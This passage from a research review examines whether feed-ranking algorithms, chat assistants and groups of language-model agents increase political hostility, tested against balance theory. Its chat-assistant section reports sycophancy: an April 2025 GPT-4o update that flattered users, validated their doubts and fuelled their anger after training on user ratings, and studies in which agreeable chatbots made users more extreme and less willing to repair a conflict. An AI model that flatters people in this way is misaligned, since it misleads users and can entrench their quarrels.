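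Most of these studies measure affective polarisation, typically with a "feeling thermometer" on which people rate a party or its supporters from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). None of the studies recorded hostile ties between users, so they test the argument's third premise only loosely. They can show whether a feed makes people more hostile to the other side, but not whether triads contribute to that hostility.

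### Engagement and stated preferences

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in a mixed order. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

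| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author's hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Reader's feeling towards the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling towards their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The chronological feed also reflects whom each user follows, so these differences come from the ranking rather than users' taste for angry accounts. But users reported their feelings right after each tweet, so the audit can't show whether those feelings lasted. The last row suggests that ranking by engagement showed people political tweets they would react to but would rather not have seen.

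Milli and colleagues then built a feed from what users said they wanted. Users had answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no" when asked whether they wanted more tweets like each one they saw, and the new feed showed the ten tweets with the best answers. It contained less hostility than the ranked feed, but almost all the reduction came from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as in the ranked feed. Users' feelings towards the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds. Milli and colleagues warn that a feed based on users' stated preferences might strengthen echo chambers.

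A preference for balance can't explain these choices. Suppose Ana reads a post in which someone on her side attacks the other side. She likes the author, and they both dislike the target. If someone on the other side attacks her side, she dislikes the author, and the author dislikes people she likes. Both triads have two negative ties, so both are balanced, yet users asked for the first kind of post and not the second. They may not enjoy attacks on their own side.

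The result also complicates a prediction from the earlier models. In Lin and colleagues' simulations, a feed that hid everything users would dislike pushed nearly everyone to the same end of a line. Content in that model has a direction but doesn't target anyone. On a real platform, a post that Ana enjoys may attack Carla's side, so a feed that hides what each of them dislikes could still regularly show both of them hostile posts.

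The new feed was drawn from only about twenty tweets, half of them selected by the engagement ranking, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed contained far fewer attacks on the other side and did not increase exposure to the user's own side.

### Values and replies

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values X promotes with those its users say they care about. In September and October 2024, the researchers surveyed 715 American users about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. They used a language model to label the values in posts from the accounts each person followed, then worked out which values made a post more likely to reach the For You feed.

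The figures below show how closely each person's ranking of the 19 values matches the ranking in various sets of posts. A score of +1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| From accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Favoured by the feed | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| They like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| They repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
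| They reply to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People follow accounts that broadly share their values, but the feed tends to promote the posts from those accounts that reflect those values least. A second study by the same team again found a mismatch for Democrats (−0.20) but a very slight match for Republicans (+0.04), so only the result for Democrats looks reliable.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. Democrats tend to reply to posts that conflict with their values, and X gives replies so much weight that the feed then shows them more such posts, as it did with Ana and Carla. The evidence for this loop is thin. Replies made up 6.8 per cent of reactions, and the researchers had value labels for only 961 reactions by 149 people. If the same share applies to those reactions, the finding rests on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal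 test.

Another, simpler explanation is that the feed favoured the same values for everybody. The values it promoted most were conformity to rules, the security of society, and tradition, and it demoted caring and dependability. Such a feed would suit most Democrats less well than most Republicans, even if nobody replied to anything.

Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, gave some support to the explanation based on replies. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier said predicting replies had been the largest source of "ragebait" (posts that provoke anger), and that X's bonus for replies to friends' posts had cut it by an order of magnitude. If Bier is right, the feed has changed substantially since the audit examined it in 2024.

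The researchers have also built a browser extension that reorders a feed according to the user's own values. In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Epstein acknowledges that the extension could do little more than reflect personal tastes, much like the feed that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences.

The main difficulty for balance theory is that the study measured the values expressed in posts rather than the tone of replies. Someone who replies to a post expressing stronger support for tradition than their own may still be polite, and may like its author. The audit supports the idea that a feed can learn from disagreement, but it can't establish that disagreement turns into hostile ties.

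### Switching the ranking off and on

Audits describe what a feed shows, but experiments are needed to measure how it affects people. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on several large experiments. One replaced participants' ranked feeds with chronological ones. They used the platforms less and saw a different mix of political content, but after three months their affective polarisation and other political attitudes had not measurably changed.

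In another of these experiments, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues showed people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, which had supplied most of what active American users saw on Facebook. People also saw less uncivil content and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation, but the change had no detectable effect on polarisation. Experiments that limited reshared posts or removed political advertisements also found no effect.

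These results count against the idea that a ranked feed quickly makes people hostile, or that a less one-sided feed quickly reverses the effect. But the ranked feed used for comparison in the chronological-feed experiment may have been unusual. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a critique of that experiment, points out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the election, and says the original analysis did not account for them. If those changes made the ranked feed milder, turning it off would have had less effect than usual.

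*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers another reason for the lack of effect. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About three quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand, so the experiment could test the effects of turning ranking on as well as off.

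Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Turning ranking off had no significant effect on opinions. Neither change affected hostility between the parties. A combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation moved by −0.004 standard deviations after ranking was turned on and by 0.002 after it was turned off.

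The shift in opinion seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. If so, the opinions of the two parties' supporters moved slightly further apart (ideological polarisation) while their feelings about each other stayed the same (no change in affective polarisation).

The ranked feed also changed whom people followed. Among users who started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, about 12 per cent of those who switched to the ranked feed followed conservative accounts, compared with 8 per cent of those who stayed. People who turned ranking off kept the accounts they already followed, and a chronological feed still shows posts from those accounts. Seven weeks without ranking therefore don't undo the effect of years of ranking on whom someone follows. Gauthier and colleagues think this may explain the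 Meta result too, though people who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed from other users in ways the survey didn't capture.

This experiment comes closest to measuring a change in the network. It shows that a feed can have a lasting effect on who follows whom. But a follow is a one-way, mostly friendly tie, often to a public figure, and the researchers did not record hostile ties, so the experiment can't show whether the connections form balanced triads.

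### Moving hostile posts up and down

A chronological feed changes many things at once. For example, it removes posts by strangers and gives more space to accounts that post often. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues left most of X's ranking alone and changed the position of hostile political posts.

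Two ten-day experiments in the summer of 2024 involved 1,256 American users in total. One moved hostile political posts far down the feed, and the other inserted extra ones. The changes were in place for the last seven days, and each experiment had its own control group. A language model scored each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of them. Such posts made up about 11 per cent of what participants saw before the changes.

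| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Warmth reported while using the feed | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
| Anger reported while using the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |

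So the order of posts can change how people feel about the other party within a week, but the confidence intervals are wide and come close to zero. They also leave it unclear how the effect varies with exposure, because cutting exposure by 91 per cent changed feelings by about as much as raising it by 23 per cent. The changes in anger had faded by the final survey.

The added posts agreed with the participant's own politics, so the experiment resembles Heider's original triangle, with a political party as the third element. The participant is inclined to like an author on their own side, and when that author attacks the other party, the participant becomes colder towards it, as balance theory predicts.

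Simple persuasion also predicts this result. To distinguish it from balance theory, researchers would have to show people attacks by authors they dislike, and the experiment had no such condition. If Ana dislikes a commentator who attacks the party she opposes, persuasion should make her colder towards that party. Balance theory predicts that she will warm to it a little, because someone she dislikes is attacking it. The other half of the study moved down hostile posts from both sides, so people may have warmed to the other party because they saw fewer attacks on their own.

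Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant change in how often people liked or reposted posts, or in the time they spent on X. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. These results weaken the claim that platforms depend on hostility to keep people's attention. A feed could still show more hostile posts because it favours political posts, a large share of which are hostile.

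### Six months on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the longest and most varied of these trials, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. The researchers chose two of the rankings themselves and the other three through a competition. The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 participants. A browser extension changed what they saw on their computers, except for a control group that kept the ordinary feeds.

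| Ranking | What it did | Effect on the polarisation index |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults, outrage and attacks on groups | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
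| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from reliable outlets of varied political leanings | −0.044 |

The index combines thermometer ratings with how comfortable people would be having friends in the other party. All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation, and together the rankings lowered the index by 0.027 standard deviations. That would move someone from the middle of the control group to about its 49th percentile. The gap between people's thermometer ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, as they became slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own.

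Stray and colleagues compare this with the long-term trend in the United States, where the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year. The reduction from the rankings equals about two and a half years of that growth. One-off attempts to reduce polarisation, most of them unrelated to feeds, have lowered it by an average of 5.4 degrees. It is unclear how long those effects last, whereas a ranking can stay in place indefinitely.

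The pooled result is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, but it was one of ten main outcomes. Ten tests at that level would produce half a false positive on average even if no ranking did anything. The researchers found no significant effect on empathy between groups or support for political violence, which one might expect to move with hostility. On the other hand, they had specified the index and the pooling in advance, and the result agrees in direction with the one from Piccardi and colleagues. (The sizes aren't strictly comparable, since the 2.1 degrees in the earlier experiment measured warmth towards the other party alone.)

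Two of the rankings come close to testing balance theory, although the researchers did not design them to do so. Diverse Approval shows people in both parties posts they should all like. In the gradual model of balance, this should make them friendlier towards each other. The ranking had no significant effect of its own, but participants might not have known that people in the other party were seeing and enjoying the same posts.

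The Challenging Stereotypes ranking comes closer to creating an unbalanced triad. If a politician Ana dislikes defends a policy she supports, she can like the politician more, like the policy less, or feel uncomfortable. This ranking slightly worsened people's experience of the platforms, by 0.064 standard deviations, as Heider's theory of tension would predict, but Add News, which doesn't systematically create such conflicts, worsened it by 0.068. Both rankings added posts from accounts that people hadn't chosen to follow, which may be enough to explain the worse experience.

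The rankings reduced daily time spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. Reducing hostility therefore doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

### Parties and people

A thermometer rating of a party is weak evidence about ties between users. Ana may become colder towards Republicans in general but keep upvoting Ben, a Republican voter whose comments on cycling she enjoys. She may also warm to Republicans and still downvote Carla. The question about friends in the index that Stray and colleagues used is closer to a measure of personal ties, but it is about people in the other party as a group.

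Most of these studies also recruit people who don't know each other. Suppose a platform has 50 million users with 300 contacts each, and researchers pick 9,386 of them at random. Only about one participant in 18 would have another participant among their contacts, and almost no triads would consist entirely of participants. So even with a complete record of participants' votes on one another, the researchers could not tell whether balance had increased.

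Changing one person's feed also affects only one member of a triad. If an experiment hides hostile posts from Ben, then Ana and Carla still see each other's posts and may still quarrel in front of his other friends. To test balance theory, researchers would need to change the feeds of whole communities, such as separate forums, and track the votes between their members.

### What people post

Even trials that follow whole communities may miss how ranking affects the people who post. Clementson (November 2026) argued in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that research has focused too much on whether ranked feeds change their readers. Ranking also rewards some messages over others, and people who post learn which ones spread. Over time, this changes what everyone can read. On this view, ranking could have large effects on the platform as a whole even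 if short trials find small ones.

The political scientist Kevin Munger had raised a similar objection to the Meta experiments, arguing that the largest effect of social media is the feedback that audiences give to people who produce content. Some producers crave the approval, and others are media companies that study their audience figures. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand readers hardly affects either. A writer with 100,000 followers will not notice a difference if five of them are in the trial.

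An invented example shows how much a trial could miss. Suppose 10 per cent of the posts on a site are hostile, and ranking gives them 20 per cent more readers than other posts. Writers copy what attracts readers, so the ratio of hostile to other posts grows by 20 per cent a month. After a year, half of all posts are hostile. Researchers then give a random group of readers a chronological feed. About 50 per cent of the posts in it are hostile, compared with 54 per cent in the ranked feed. The researchers would therefore measure a difference of 4 or 5 percentage points, although ranking has raised the hostile share of the ranked feed by more than 40 percentage points over the year.

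The growth in this example is far too regular, and real readers might tire of the hostility and leave. Clementson's article is a commentary on misinformation and doesn't estimate the size of the effect. But some researchers who ran these studies share the critics' view that the effect matters. Milli and colleagues note that an audit at one moment can't capture changes in what people write, and that the ranking may already have influenced the chronological feed they used for comparison. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them for everyone, because writers would adjust and less polarised users would share less polarising posts. Their experiment couldn't test whether either change would happen.

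The models of feedback loops strengthen this argument. In Lin and colleagues' model, users and creators pull one another towards two opposite poles, but the field experiments leave nearly all the creators as they were. Few writers change their style within a week because of what a small group of strangers saw. Participants in the study by Piccardi and colleagues saw an average of 158 posts a day, or about 1,100 in a week, which is slightly more than the thousand steps the simulations needed. But nobody knows how far a real post moves its reader compared with a step in the model, so these counts don't show that a week is long enough.

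Australia's 2026 plan to make chronological feeds the default could provide a much larger test, if it takes effect. Many people would probably stay with the new default, as most participants in the study by Gauthier and colleagues stayed with the old one. Writers with mainly Australian audiences would then have less reason to write for the ranking, but those with many readers abroad would still have reason to do so. People would still see the accounts they had followed under the ranked feed, so the first few months might show little change. Unless the government introduced the rule in stages, there would be no control group within Australia. Researchers testing balance theory would also need pre-change records of who liked and disliked whom.

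## Whether chat assistants change the answer

People also react to chat assistants such as ChatGPT, which write their own answers instead of ranking other people's posts. Ana doesn't meet Carla in these conversations, but Ana's reactions can still affect Carla in three ways. The company behind the assistant may train one model on everybody's ratings. An assistant that remembers Ana may take her side, which could change how she treats Carla. And a platform may use Ana's chats to decide whose posts she sees.

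### One model trained on everyone's ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes responses to prompts, the company scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

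OpenAI also relied on users' approval when it decided to launch the update. A small group had tried it and seemed to like it, although some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. It's unclear how much of the flattery came from ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

A thumbs-down in a chat assistant is an explicit dislike of an answer, and it creates no tie between two users. Training the model on everyone's pooled ratings also pushes it towards one behaviour for everybody. Suppose 55 per cent of users approve of answers in favour of nuclear power and 45 per cent approve of answers against it. If the model has to give everyone the same answer, arguing in favour gets the most approval. A recommender, by contrast, might give the 45 per cent a feed of their own.

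A model that behaves the same way with everyone can still give them different answers. If users reveal their opinions in the way they phrase a question, a model could please nearly all of them by agreeing with whoever is asking. It would tell both Ana and Carla that they are right about nuclear power, even though they hold opposite views. Such a model supports however many opinions users already have and has no tendency to sort them into two camps.

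OpenAI said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also promised more personalisation, which would let the assistant's behaviour differ more between users.

### Assistants that agree with the user

Memory can increase an assistant's sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations between a chatbot and 38 students at American colleges. They had five models give personal advice, with and without information about the student. A profile of the student based on these conversations increased agreement by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or for GPT 5.1, the newest of the five.

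The students also rated political explanations from two of the models. The explanations moved closer to a student's own views only when the model had inferred those views correctly. GPT 4.1 Mini's inferences were at least roughly correct for 71 per cent of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45 per cent.

An agreeable assistant could make opinions more extreme. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants had a short conversation about a political issue, such as gun control or abortion, with a chatbot instructed either to validate or to challenge their views. A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty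 by 4.0 points, while the disagreeable one made attitudes 2.3 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the third experiment in more detail. Some chatbots supported their position with facts, while others only validated or disagreed. Agreeable and disagreeable chatbots had different effects on the extremity of people's opinions only when they gave facts. One-sided information therefore seems to move opinions, while validation mainly makes the conversation more enjoyable.

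Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found the opposite of what most researchers expected. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, including forecasting the stock market, sharing money with a stranger and judging public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without help or after talking to an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. The researchers measured polarisation as the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

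The ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, yet it narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version narrowed it less, but didn't significantly widen it compared with no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, 82 per cent of whom had predicted that the chatbot would polarise choices. The chatbot probably narrowed the gap because even a biased adviser mentions things people haven't considered. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate.

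Neither study found that an ordinary chatbot pushed people further in their original direction. Their results differ for chatbots instructed to flatter, perhaps because people have firmer views about abortion than about most of the tasks that Conlon and Schwardmann used. Participants in the study by Rathje and colleagues preferred an agreeable chatbot to a disagreeable one, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants enjoyed the more sycophantic chatbot less than the ordinary one. If real users feel the same way, training on ratings would reward flattery only up to a point.

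These experiments used short conversations, so there is little evidence on long-term use. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model of a longer exchange, in which a user proposes a hunch, the assistant agrees, and the user returns with a bolder version. In this model, even a perfectly rational user can spiral into a delusion. The model has only one user and one assistant, so it can explain how a person becomes extreme but not how a population divides.

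### Why the theorem predicts nothing here

If a million people each have a tie to the same assistant and no ties to one another, the network is a star with the assistant at the centre. Like any network without cycles, it is balanced whatever the signs of its ties.

The assistant could make every user's opinions more extreme, or more moderate, without changing any signs. The theorem would hold in both cases, so it can't predict which will happen. If memory makes each user's assistant different enough to count separately, the star becomes a million separate pairs, which also have no cycles.

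Cycles appear once users also have ties to one another. Suppose Ana and Carla both like the assistant and dislike each other. This triad is unbalanced, but Ana sees only her own conversations. If the assistant tells her that Carla is in the wrong, it seems to her to share her dislike, and Heider would count her view of the situation as balanced. If Carla gets the same support, neither woman has any tension to resolve, and the assistant could keep their quarrel going by agreeing with both.

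Experiments on real quarrels offer some support for this idea. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked people to discuss a past conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot felt more in the right, and were less willing to repair the relationship, than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. The sycophantic answers were also less likely to mention the other person. In the published version, Cheng and colleagues report that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did.

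This is the closest evidence that an assistant can affect ties between people. It concerns what people intended to do rather than what they later did, and Conlon and Schwardmann point out that it has no comparison with people who didn't use a chatbot. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether talking to a sycophantic assistant is better or worse than brooding alone.

Other chatbots seem to improve relations between groups. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested chatbots that either disagreed with a user from their own party or agreed with one from the other party. Heider's theory fits the result in the title. When someone from Ana's own party attacks her opinion, she can reduce the tension by liking the party less. When an opponent supports her opinion, she can reduce it by liking the opponent more. Both changes narrow the gap between her feelings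 about the two parties. She may also learn that the parties disagree less than she thought.

In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), people who had talked to a chatbot representing the other party were more likely to choose such a conversation afterwards than people who had talked about cats or dogs. For a Democrat of average political extremity, the study's statistical model estimates the probabilities at about 67 and 60 per cent respectively. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) found that the effects of arguing with an AI depended on which side people argued for. Defending their own side softened their attitudes immediately. Writing arguments for the opposing side may have had a slower, longer-lasting effect, but the long-term sample was small.

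### Assistants that choose posts

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to personalise posts, videos and advertisements on its platforms (Meta, 2025). In Meta's example, a user who chats about hiking then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots. Nusca (2025) reports in *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* that users can't opt out. Meta promised not to use conversations about political views or religion to choose advertisements, but its announcement included no such promise about posts.

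Here the assistant supplies data to a recommender, so the four premises apply as before. A chat could be better evidence of a tie than a vote is. Ana might tell the assistant that she can't stand Carla, or that she resents Ben's friendship with her, and no button on a post lets her express either. But if the system records only the subject, an hour of complaints about Carla's politics counts as an interest in politics, and Ana may see more of it. The feed would then lose the sign of her feelings, as X's does when it treats every reply alike. It is unclear from Meta's announcement whether its system records users' feelings about people or only the subjects they discuss.

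Other tools let users give the instructions themselves. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) describes MySky, a feed on Bluesky with more than 60,000 daily users. Users move sliders to set how much of the feed comes from accounts they follow, from posts those accounts liked or from popular posts, and how strongly the ranking favours engaging posts, constructive posts and politics. An assistant could turn a written request such as "less politics, more from my friends" into settings like these.

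Whether such control would reduce hostility depends on what people ask for. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences still contained most of the attacks on the other side. There is still very little evidence about what people request from these tools or how those requests change their relationships.

### Groups of language-model agents

A few researchers have tested balance by giving language models ties to one another. In *Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance*, Cisneros-Velarde (2024) grouped three copies of a model and gave each a positive or negative attitude towards each of the others, which makes six one-way ties and 64 possible starting patterns. Over ten rounds, the copies received information about the others' attitudes towards one another and updated their own. Cisneros-Velarde ran each pattern ten times in each of six settings, which varied the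 wording and the information the copies used.

| Model | Runs ending in balance, lowest to highest setting | Most common balanced result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 19–100% | Three friends |
| Llama 3 8B | 0–98% | Three friends |
| Mistral | 8–23% | Three enemies |

The study counted three mutual enemies as balanced, under the weak definition of balance, and required each pair to feel the same way about each other. Five of the 64 starting patterns (7.8 per cent) already met these conditions. In two settings, Mistral's agents ended up balanced in exactly that share of runs, so there is no sign that they moved towards balance there.

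The results depended heavily on wording. When Llama 3 70B updated its "appraisal" of the other agents, every run in one setting ended in balance. When it updated its "opinion" of them under the same rule, only 19 per cent did. In groups of six or ten, the models that reached balance mostly reached only weak balance.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of social simulations with language models, repeated the three-agent experiment. The original instructions listed everyone's relationships, and current models identified which theory the experiment was testing. Some agents mentioned Heider's theory in their reasoning. In the new version, agents had varied personalities and had to work out who liked whom from a group discussion. The share of balanced outcomes fell from 60.7 to 34.4 per cent.

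Making the agents work out the relationships made little difference by itself. Hiding the purpose of the experiment lowered the share by 26 percentage points, and giving the agents varied personalities lowered it by 14. In the new version, an agent with two friends who were enemies typically remarked on the conflict but kept both friendships.

These experiments are weak evidence about people. A model trained on text about balance theory can reproduce the pattern without feeling any tension, and a model trained to be agreeable may keep both friends for reasons that don't apply to Ben. The results are relevant to sites whose users are language models, but there is little direct evidence from those sites either. On Moltbook, a network of AI agents, *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) counted 3,415,904 upvotes and 11,197 downvotes. If positive and negative ties were assigned at random in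 the same proportions, about 99 per cent of triads would be balanced because negative ties would be so rare.

*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics in Large Language Model Agents* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) examines about 32,000 agents on another such site, Chirper.ai. Among agents with clear political leanings, the network of follows scored 0.78 on one measure of polarisation, compared with 0.33 to 0.42 in human networks. On a measure of how strongly users follow others with similar politics, it scored only 0.13, compared with 0.58 for humans. Agents on Chirper.ai can dislike posts, so researchers might be able to test structural balance with the site's records, but the political comparison used only follows, which don't record negative ties.
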